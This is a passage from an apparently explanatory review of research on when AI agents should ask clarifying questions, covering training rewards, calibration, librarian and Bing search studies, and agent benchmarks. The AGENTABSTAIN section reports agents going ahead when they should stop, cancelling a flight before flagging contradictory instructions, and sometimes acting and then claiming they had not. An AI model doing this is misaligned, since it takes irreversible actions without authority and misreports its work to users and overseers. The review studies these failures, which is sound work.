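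An agent also needs candidate questions to choose from. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, took theirs from requests for more details on technical help forums. In one example, someone wants help configuring a computer that runs the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the person can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking the make of their wifi card is less useful, because it is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version is too specific, because a no would rule out only that version.

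To rank candidate questions for a post, Rao and Daumé's program calculates

value(*q*) = Σ P(*a*) × U(post + *a*)

For each possible answer to a question, the program multiplies the probability of getting that answer by how useful the post would be with the answer added, then adds up the results. The researchers collected 77,097 posts, each paired with a question someone had asked and the reply, and trained the program on about 80% of them. The candidate questions for each post were those people had asked about the ten most similar posts, including the original.

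Ten technical experts judged 500 of these sets, with two experts on each. They seldom agreed on the best question (a kappa of 0.15), but agreed more on which questions were reasonable (0.58). In 27.7% of cases, at least one expert had called the program's first choice the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar neural network that didn't use the formula, and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. The formula's advantage may therefore have come largely from picking out each post's original question.

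The formula ranks questions, but it isn't enough to determine whether to ask any of them, because it doesn't subtract the person's effort in replying or compare the result with answering straight away. It also measures how complete the post would become, which isn't quite the same as whether anyone could then solve the problem.

### Training models to ask better questions

Newer methods train a language model to ask useful questions by letting it practice and giving it a numerical reward for good choices. They differ mainly in what they reward.

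Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for bringing the model closer to the user's true goal. They measure how probable the model finds a written description of that goal before and after the exchange:

reward = average log P(goal, with the question and answer) − average log P(goal, without them)

The average is over the words of the description. If the typical probability of each word doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. An exchange that makes the goal seem less likely gets a negative reward, and not asking gets zero.

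The researchers used this reward to train a small model that watches an agent handle shop and airline requests and sometimes asks the user a question. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

Across five agents, the share of tasks completed rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger untrained model, which asked 2.6, the share fell slightly to 23.0%. For one agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models raised the share by almost the same amount, so the trained model's main advantage was that it asked about a quarter as many questions. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so its average gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent.

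Unclear requests were only a small part of the difficulty for at least one of the agents, Qwen3-8B. It completed 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained question-asker, and 18.0% when it received the full goal at the start.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The reward for how to ask is similar to Deng's, but it measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. A fixed copy of the model does the scoring, so the standard doesn't shift as the model being trained changes. The reward for when to ask depends on whether people had labeled the request as ambiguous:

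| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

These figures imply a threshold like Horvitz's. If a request has probability *b* of being ambiguous, asking gives an average reward of 0.6*b* − 0.3, and not asking gives −0.3*b*. Counting only this reward, the model does better by asking when *b* is above one third. If the bottom-right figure were +0.3, the threshold would be one half.

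After training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions in a financial test and 26.0% of the clear ones. An untrained version that could choose whether to ask did so for 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. But only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, about 61% of the trained model's requests for clarification were unnecessary, because clear questions far outnumber ambiguous ones.

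Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate, with an overlap with the correct answer of 0.700 instead of 0.768. In one example, the user wanted the amount of a tax loss that a company could carry forward, and the table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the user just reworded the question. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

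Rewarding an agent for gaining information can still encourage questions that don't affect the outcome. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking whether the user has a deadline helps the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer only reveals something about them.

Their method measures the value of a question directly. During training, it runs the same task several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. The question's value is the difference in average success:

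value of the question = average result after asking it − average result without adding it

A second, smaller model learns to predict this difference, and the finished agent asks only if the prediction is above zero. The researchers remeasure these values throughout training because they change with the agent's abilities. A question doesn't help an agent that ignores the answer, and it may become unnecessary once the agent learns to do well without the answer.

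This method had the highest average score in all ten tests with a 4-billion-parameter model. It completed 63.7% of tasks in a travel test, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. It also correctly judged whether an instruction was missing details 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Two of the other gains were less than one percentage point, smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers used information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions to explore in training, the agent did worse in all six settings they compared.

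Training with any of the three methods requires knowing what the user wanted. That is easy with a simulated user, but people who send real requests rarely supply a complete description to check against. CLEAT's repeated runs would be even harder with real people, since someone who has just answered a question can't repeat the task as if the question had never been asked.

### Can the agent trust its own confidence?

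The 86% threshold is useful only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, so that when it is 86% sure, it is right about 86% of the time. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence for a group of guesses, but only 70% of them are right. It will act, because 90% is above the threshold. With the values for deleting reports, acting is worth 0.70 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.81. If a wrong deletion is worth −5, acting is worth −0.80 on average.

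Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five task sets in the study. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the tasks and the instructions. The model was rating its confidence in the agent's actions, so the gap includes failures unrelated to misreading the request.

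Matsnev had agents report how much a request left unspecified as a score separate from their confidence. An agent might be unsure because a shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the person never mentioned a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Agents that reported separate scores were better at asking about underspecified requests and not asking about complete ones. On a set of household tasks, they averaged 73% higher on this measure than agents that reported only a single confidence score.

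Even so, the same number meant different things from different models. Matsnev removed details from half of the household tasks and tried several cut-offs for asking. With a cut-off of 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked for clarification on 97.7% of the incomplete tasks, and GPT-5.1 on 3.7%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raised GPT-5.1's figure to 62.1%. If a developer switches models but keeps the same cut-off, an agent that used to ask when it should could therefore almost never ask.

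Calibration is harder to check for interpretations than for facts. A developer can check a model's answer about a capital city against an atlas, but to learn whether the model understood "old reports", they would have to ask the person who wrote the request. If they relied on outside raters instead, they might calibrate the model to the raters' guesses.

### Who decides what a question costs?

The values in Horvitz's rule are those of the person receiving the help, so they vary from person to person. Someone dictating instructions while driving may find a question much more disruptive than someone at a desk. If asking is worth only 0.7 to the driver when the guess was right and 0.4 when it was wrong, the agent should act whenever it is more than 57% sure, instead of 86%. LookOut let people set the values themselves, or choose the two probabilities at which it would start asking and acting.

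Berant and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a conversation's score for each question the model asked, and stated the size of the penalty in the model's instructions. Models that only received these instructions didn't adjust their behaviour properly, even when told to reason about the penalty. A model trained with many different penalties did adjust, including to penalties it hadn't seen before. The researchers left working out the right penalty for each person to future research.

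Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to the fifth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Someone may happily answer one question about their reports but give up on the agent after five. Timing matters too. If the agent asks just after the person has left for lunch, a question that takes ten seconds to answer could delay the work by an hour.

### Readings the agent never considers

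An agent can only compare the readings it has generated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant uses a language model to suggest a small set of possible intents, then scores how well each fits the conversation. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But if the right intent isn't in the set, the probabilities can be misleading. Suppose an agent gives one reading 95% of the probability among those in its set, but there is a 20% chance that the person meant something outside that set. The reading is then only 76% likely to be right (0.8 × 0.95), which is below the threshold for acting.

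A clarifying question may not reveal a misunderstanding if it draws only on the interpretations the agent has already considered. Suppose a person asks an agent to delete the old reports, and the agent considers only different cut-off dates for "old". It asks, "Do you mean the reports from before 2020?" The person says yes, thinking of the annual reports. The agent is now almost certain, and deletes the 2018 template that the person fills in every month.

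Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can calculate the effect of every possible answer. CLEAT chooses from a fixed set of topics to ask about. Both restrictions make the value of a question easier to estimate, but they leave less room for an answer the agent didn't expect. If the agent showed the person the names of the files it was about to delete, they might spot the template, even though the agent had no reason to ask about it.

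## Do clarifying questions help the people who are asked?

Even if an agent has good reason to ask a question, the person may ignore it, resent it or give the wrong answer. Reference librarians have long faced this problem, because they often need to question people before they can help them. Search engines have since tried asking questions on a much larger scale.

### Asking people why

Library studies suggest that about half of opening requests need some discussion before a librarian can answer them. Some involve simple misunderstandings. *Oranges and Peaches* (Dewdney and Michell, 1996) analyses examples of these, most of them reported by librarians, and takes its title from a request that turned out to be for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Few people would mind being asked which book they meant.

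People may be sensitive about their reasons for wanting information. Taylor thought the reason was probably the most critical thing to learn, and Kilian's *Right answers to wrong questions* (2025) argues that people's requests are an unreliable and even counterproductive basis for helping them with a task. But *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) says that librarians are often told to avoid asking "Why do you want this information?" A blog summary of that article, *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), explains that people may find the question intrusive and respond with hostility. Someone who wants a book on divorce, for example, may not want to explain why.

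Dewdney and Michell suggest two ways to make the question more acceptable. One is to give context for it. A librarian might say, "We have legal guides and personal accounts, so it would help to know what you need the book for." The other is neutral questioning, which invites people to describe their situation without seeming to demand a justification. A librarian might ask, "What would you like the book to help you with?" A closed question, such as Radford's (2007) example "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?", limits the person to the answers on offer.

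The 1997 article argues mainly from theories of language and communication, so it is better evidence for why bluntly asking "why?" might offend people than for how often it does.

Asking questions is only part of what librarians do. Nordlie (1999) compared records of people searching online alone with conversations between library users and librarians. Both groups started with queries that were too general for what they wanted, but the searches with a librarian succeeded far more often. Nordlie concluded that making contact, creating trust and ensuring understanding mattered more than the librarian's questions. The librarians' skill at searching presumably helped too, so an assistant that copied only their questions might not succeed as often.

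### A question above the search results

In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million displays of clarifying questions on Bing, covering 5.5 million different queries. Each question appeared between the search box and the results, with up to five answers to choose from. Clicking an answer started a new search, but people could ignore the question and read the results below it.

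People clicked on clarifying questions at 1.52 times the average rate when the query was faceted and 0.70 times when it was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that the top results often already cover the dominant meaning of an ambiguous query, so most people have no reason to answer.

People also clicked more when the question suited their query. "What would you like to know about ___?" fits almost any query and had a relatively low click rate. "Who are you shopping for?" and "What are you trying to do?" make sense for fewer queries and got much higher click rates. The largest relative difference was about 500%, between "Which ___ do you mean?" and "What are you trying to do?" Some of that difference probably comes from the queries rather than the wording, since "Which ___ do you mean?" is natural to ask about an ambiguous query.

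Librarians try to avoid asking questions like "What are you trying to do?" Bing's version may have seemed less intrusive because people could click a ready-made answer or ignore the question, without explaining themselves to anyone.

A question can also alert people to a choice they hadn't noticed. "What version of Windows are you looking for?" had a high click rate, even though Windows 10 got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. The researchers think people in cases like this assume one meaning and notice the ambiguity only after searching. In 7.3% of interactions with these questions, people clicked more than one answer, perhaps because they were exploring a subject and used the answers as a menu.

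Zamani and colleagues measured whether clarifying questions helped by counting two signs of dissatisfaction: leaving a result soon after clicking it, and quickly typing a similar query. Sessions in which people used the questions showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall. The researchers warn that this comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing did not ask a question for many queries. People also chose whether to use the questions, and those who did presumably saw an answer that looked right. A randomized experiment would be more convincing, but the researchers say it would be hard to interpret, since clicking an answer leads to a new query and a new page of results.

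### Popular questions and good questions

A question with a high click rate isn't necessarily good. Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020) released *MIMICS*, a collection of Bing's clarifying questions that includes click data and quality ratings. The largest set covers 414,362 queries from September 2019, each with one question that people saw at least ten times. Only 17% of these questions got any clicks, although the researchers chose a varied sample that doesn't reflect Bing's overall click rate.

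They scored clicks from 0 (none) to 10. For a smaller set of queries, trained annotators rated the questions as bad (0), fair (1) or good (2):

| | Average click score | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| One-word queries | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Five-word queries | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| "Which ___ do you mean?" | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| "What are you trying to do?" | 3.38 | 1.00 |

The most popular question had the lowest rating, but annotators rated only three examples of it. Question ratings are scarce because 2,490 of the 2,832 items in the smaller set read "select one to refine your search", which annotators did not rate as a question. The pattern for longer queries is better supported. Annotators also rated the results page behind each answer, and these ratings averaged 1.98 for one-word queries and 1.78 for five-word queries.

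Clicks and ratings probably differ because they measure different things. The annotators judged whether a question was fluent and whether it distinguished the possible intents, but they had to guess what those intents were. Someone who clicks an answer knows what they want, but not whether the answer will lead to it. Many of the longer queries were full questions, and if the first results hadn't answered them, people may have been willing to click anything that looked promising.

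The larger Bing study found that even the size of an answer on the screen helped predict how many clicks it would get. A developer who chose questions by click rate could therefore end up with questions that attract attention without helping.

### What a bad question does

Zou (2021), in *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested the effect of quality directly. In this study, 106 students and staff at two universities searched for information and bookmarked the pages they thought relevant, using a search page modelled on Bing's. Most of their searches brought up a clarifying question, chosen at random from a set of varying quality. One task was to find the scientific name of the Idaho state flower:

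| Quality | Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | What do you want to know about the Idaho state flag? | Year adopted, pictures, history, designer, colors |
| Middling | What do you want to know about the Idaho State flower? | Growing seasons, growing conditions, history, color, year adopted |
| Good | What do you want to know about the Idaho State flower? | Growing seasons, growing conditions, history, color, scientific name |

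The middling and good questions have the same wording, but only the good one offers the answer that the person needs. The next table shows what happened on the page of results after people clicked an answer, compared with searches that had no question:

| | No question | Off-topic | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookmarks | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Quality of results (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
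| Seconds on the page | 56 | 37 | 34 | 74 |

Good questions raised the number of correct bookmarks by 60%, while off-topic ones led to almost no correct bookmarks. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), the journal article on the study, calls middling questions harmful as well, but the evidence for that is weaker. People bookmarked fewer pages after middling questions, but they found about as many correct ones as they did without a question, and spent less time on the page.

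Over a whole task, people who saw good questions and clicked on answers made an average of 3.17 correct bookmarks, compared with 2.40 for people who saw no questions. They also rated their satisfaction at 3.26 out of 5, compared with 2.88, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But people who saw good questions and never clicked rated theirs at only 2.70. The people who clicked may have been those whose needs matched the answers, so a fairer test would compare everyone who saw a question with everyone who didn't.

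A bad question also made people less likely to use a good one later. They clicked good questions 74% of the time if they hadn't seen a worse one first, and about half the time if they had. Interest faded in any case as people kept searching. They clicked 40% of the questions that came with their first search and 11% of those that came with their fourth.

### Asking every time or only when the question is good

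In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study in which 89 crowd workers completed 241 search tasks. In one task, workers had to find information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. The low-quality question asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The middling one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and one possible answer was "No, Bellevue in Washington". The good one asked which Bellevue they were interested in and listed five, including the right one.

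Some people saw a question with every search, and others saw only questions of one quality:

| What people saw | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Found the system helpful | Correct bookmarks per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 |
| A question every time, including good ones | 3.32 | 62% | 2.47 | 109 |
| Only good questions | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 |
| Only middling questions | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 |
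| Only low-quality questions | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 |

People who saw only good questions were more satisfied and found more correct pages in less time than people who got a question with every search. But the satisfaction ratings vary a lot within each group, and the researchers report no significance test for this comparison, so some of the differences may be noise. For example, people who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied, yet they found slightly more correct pages than people who saw no questions.

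Middling questions did not visibly reduce satisfaction in the Bellevue study, perhaps because they were a different kind of middling question from those in the Idaho study. The answer "No, Bellevue in Washington" is awkward but leads to the right place, whereas none of the middling answers about the Idaho flower led to its scientific name. People in the Bellevue study clicked middling questions about as often as good ones (66% and 63%), while people in the Idaho study clicked them much less often (17% and 62%). Whether the right answer is on the list seems to matter more than how well the question is worded.

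Zou and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which clarifying questions people would click, so that a search engine could hold back poor ones. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for always predicting a click or always predicting none. Much of its accuracy came from data on how long the person's mouse had lingered over earlier questions. But the MIMICS ratings suggest that a click is an imperfect sign of a good question, so a search engine using this model could still show some poor ones.

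### How many questions people will answer

Bing asked one question at a time, and most people didn't need to answer it. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested a shopping system that depended on a series of questions. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product. The description then disappeared, and the participant tried to find the product by answering questions such as whether a certain feature was relevant to it. Participants could reply "yes", "no" or "not sure", and after each reply the system updated a grid of sixteen product pictures. They could stop at any time.

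For 53 of the participants, the system secretly used the correct answer whatever they said. For the other 48, it used their own answers:

| | System used correct answers | System used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (average) | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
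| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People answered a surprising number of questions, but each took only about seven seconds, and they could see the pictures changing as they answered. They had also agreed to take part for pay. Afterward, about half of the first group said they would be willing to answer six to ten questions.

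Wrong answers seem to have made the task much longer. At an error rate of 12.2%, someone who answers fourteen questions will get one or two wrong, and each mistake pushes the right product further down the list. The system then has to ask more questions to recover, and some of those will seem irrelevant. The errors were concentrated in a few questions, which the researchers think may have been ambiguous. Removing those questions might help more than asking people to be more careful, because people spent about as long on their wrong answers as on their right ones.

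The error rate for real shoppers could be higher or lower. Real shoppers don't have to remember someone else's product, but they may not have decided what they want, in which case some questions have no right answer yet.

### When the assistant waits for an answer

A person using Bing could ignore a clarifying question because the results were already on the page. If an assistant stops work until it gets an answer, everyone has to respond, including people like the 38% in Zou's first study who skipped even a good question. So the benefits for people who chose to click probably overstate how much an assistant's users would gain from having to answer.

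But an assistant's question may also prevent a much bigger mistake. A searcher who gets results for the wrong Bellevue can see the problem and try again in a few seconds, but the manager whose sales report covered the wrong twelve months sent it to the board. One question about the financial year would have been worth a short delay, even if most managers found it slightly annoying. Search studies can't show whether preventing serious mistakes outweighs the added delay, because they measure neither the burden of waiting nor the harm from a serious mistake.

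Voice systems are a closer comparison, since there is usually nothing to read while the system waits for an answer. Zamani and colleagues cite a 2018 voice search experiment by Johannes Kiesel and others, which concluded that people like being asked to clarify. Alexa's developers assumed the opposite when they decided to replace failed requests silently. Both could be right, since people may welcome one question in an experiment but tire of repeated questions at home.

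Wrong answers matter more when the system acts on them. A shopper can see the wrong products appear and keep going, but someone who says yes too quickly to an agent may not notice the mistake until the files are gone. Wrong answers also reduce the benefit of asking. The earlier example of an agent that was 70% sure what "old reports" meant assumed that the person would answer correctly, so asking raised the agent's chance of success to 100%. If people answered wrongly 12% of the time, asking would raise it to only 88%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 30.

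Much of the recent evidence on assistants' questions, including the work of Nguyen-Hien's and Berant's teams, comes from simulated users, which may never answer wrongly or get tired of answering. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu had already criticized tests of search systems for assuming that people will correctly answer every question. Their participants gave wrong answers between an eighth and a sixth of the time, even though they had just read a full description of what they were looking for. Simulations that leave out wrong answers or people who give up probably make asking questions look better than it is.

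Recent studies with real people don't necessarily settle whether an assistant should ask clarifying questions. For example, *Do Images Clarify* (Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025), a study with 73 participants, tested the effect of adding images to clarifying questions in conversational search. A more direct test would have an assistant question a random half of its users and handle the other half's requests without asking. It would then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never replied, and check some days later whether they had got what they wanted.

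In the meantime, an assistant can often make its question as easy to ignore as Bing's by doing the work and putting the question at the top of its response. A poor question would then take the person only a moment to read.

An agent that is about to erase files has to wait for a reply, so the quality of its question matters more. The librarians' advice to give some context is useful here. "Why do you want to delete these?" might sound like a challenge. The agent could instead say, "If you need disk space, deleting the recordings would free up much more than the reports. Is that what this is for?" The person can then see why the agent is asking, and someone who only wants to stop colleagues from quoting outdated figures can easily say so.

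## Do current assistants ask, assume or fail to notice?

Before an assistant can ask a useful question, it has to notice that a request leaves something open. In October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested whether three deep research agents (DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools) notice this.

### Research agents that seldom ask

The researchers started with almost 900 complete research questions. A language model wrote vaguer versions by removing limits on scope, replacing technical terms with generic words, removing preferences about the answer, or doing all three. For example, a question about the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* became one about "a fungus". The researchers checked the new versions by hand. Another model then graded each agent's report on how well it answered the complete question.

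They also sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table covers the vaguest versions, with ranges across three sets of questions:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
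| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |

When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked about more than 10% of any set. Leaving out scope or technical terms generally did more damage than leaving out preferences.

The reports' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader might not suspect that the assistant had misread the question. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

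Showing no recognition isn't always a fault. Another question was about how methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. The question still makes sense without "moderate-to-severe", and DR Tulu got full marks for both versions. The scores may also understate how well GPT-5.4 performs. Nobody answered its questions, so the runs in which it asked them presumably scored badly.

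### Acting when it should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents can tell when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair but not the other, where a single change makes it wrong to go ahead. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the task where it should stop, the file's own data gives 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

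To pass a pair, an agent has to complete the first task's critical steps and, on the second task, refuse or ask for clarification instead of acting. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25%.

The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Across all models, the figures were 80.6% and 59.1%, so the more common error was going ahead when the model should have held back.

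Models passed about 51% of pairs in which the second task lacked a necessary detail, 39% of those in which the requested action was ambiguous, and 67% of those in which the agent lacked a tool it needed. They probably did best on the missing-tool pairs because an agent can guess a missing detail but can't easily do without a tool.

On tasks where agents should have stopped, they stopped and said so in 60% of runs. In 18% they stopped without explaining, and in 20% they went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In 3% they acted and then claimed they had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

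When a problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Agents held back no more often when a task would change something (58.5%) than when it only called for a report (61.8%). Under Horvitz's rule, they should have needed more confidence before making a change that was hard to undo.

These scores don't show how often agents asked, because a refusal counts as much as a question. A person who gets a bare refusal may still have to work out what to change.

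### Which missing facts matter

An agent that notices several gaps has to choose which to ask about. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied this choice using 500 issue reports from real software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-5 rewrote every report in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information. On 700 of these rewrites, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

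The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information mattered, using Shapley values. This method divides the credit for a result among several factors by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. In a separate experiment, they had GPT-5 ask questions about the shortened reports:

| Kind of information | Share of estimated importance | Share of GPT-5's questions |
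|---|---|---|
| Error information, such as an error message | 34% | 10% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% | 16% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 20% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14% | 30% |
| What the software should do instead | 11% | 22% |
| Outside references | 7% | 2% |

The error itself seemed to matter most, but GPT-5 asked three times as often about steps to reproduce the problem. The estimates of how much each kind of information matters have overlapping uncertainty ranges and come from a single agent, so their order is only a rough guide.

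A question about an important fact is no use if the person can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be requests for something specific that the person could see or copy, such as "Share the stack trace" (a program's record of where it failed). Unanswerable ones were often about how the software worked internally, such as "What is the middleware execution order?"

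Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this standard. The standard is strict, since someone may know which version of a program they use but leave it out of their report.

On 250 of the tasks, the agent solved 22.4% without asking questions, 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions, and 41.6% with the full report. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions. A much smaller model, trained to ask about important facts that people could supply, asked an average of 3.0, and the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with those answers. That is only three more tasks than with GPT-5's questions, so the smaller model improved on GPT-5 mainly by asking less of the user.

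### Too few questions and too many

Su and Cardie's tests of ten models on AmbigQA questions showed a very strong bias towards answering. Most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when told to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5%. The recognition rates overstate how well the models could detect ambiguity, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous. The instruction to answer also gave them little encouragement to ask for clarification, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

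Later models ask more, but at very different rates. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and provided a simulated user who knew the missing details. These are the results for 100 tasks that required agents to choose and use software tools:

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved with no user to ask | Solved with a user to ask |
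|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5 but improved by almost the same amount. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, which raised its share of tasks solved by 22 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on these tasks.

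The same agent can ask needless questions and fail to ask necessary ones. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 database and programming tasks to test whether agents would ask about them. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. On programming tasks, Claude asked about 35% of the gaps, and only 26% of its questions addressed one.

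With full information, the four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5–39%. The drop was steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in about 14% of attempts. Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this, because many gaps became visible only during the work. Given only the task description, Claude asked questions about 11% of the gaps.

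Limiting the questions an agent can ask may also remove useful ones. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent set up engineering design problems from written briefs. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then allowed questions only about details the agent had marked as assumptions. This stopped the unnecessary questions, but the agent lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some of the assumptions it had marked. *iPrefBench* (2026) similarly found that agents on mobile phones worded their questions well but often failed to recognize when they needed to ask one.

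*PersonaCUABench* tests newer models with simulated users who describe 74 web tasks in their own words and sometimes leave out requirements. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and each of the other seven models in under 5%. On tasks such as sending a message or making a booking, GPT-6 Astra asked in 54% of runs and Grok 4.6 in 3%.

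Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Users may have welcomed some of the questions about things they had already stated. On action tasks where the user had requested a review first, agents asked questions in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm the details.

### Why models might prefer to answer

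One possible reason for the bias towards answering is how developers collect ratings. They train assistants partly on people's choices between two responses to the same message, and raters judge a clarifying question before it has helped anyone.

Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave they get. An assistant could answer 25, which is right for full-time staff, or ask whether they work full time. If seven out of ten raters imagine a full-time employee, most of the ten will probably prefer the immediate answer. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the model learns to answer 25, although asking would have led to the right answer for everyone.

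*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes judging a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. Annotators reply to each question based on how they interpreted the request, then judge whether the final answer fits that interpretation. If asking first works no better or worse than answering directly, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages unnecessary questions.

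The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that it accounts for current models' habits. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide uncertainty when expressing it earns no reward, but they didn't test this. Trinh and colleagues found that a model asked better questions after training that rewarded it for doing so. This shows that rewards can change the habit, but not that ratings created it. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every attempt at the tool tasks, so if its developers also used such ratings, the ratings don't always prevent a model from asking.

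Models may also have learned from people to guess instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about an ambiguous reference and tended to act on a guess, though language models sometimes did ask.

### Asking or stating an assumption

An assistant that notices a gap can also state an assumption and continue. In three of four conditions in Wen and colleagues' tests, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. The assumptions didn't necessarily cause the loss, because the agents may have stated them mainly when a question was especially vague, as the researchers suggest. The scoring also gave no credit for making a misreading easy to correct.

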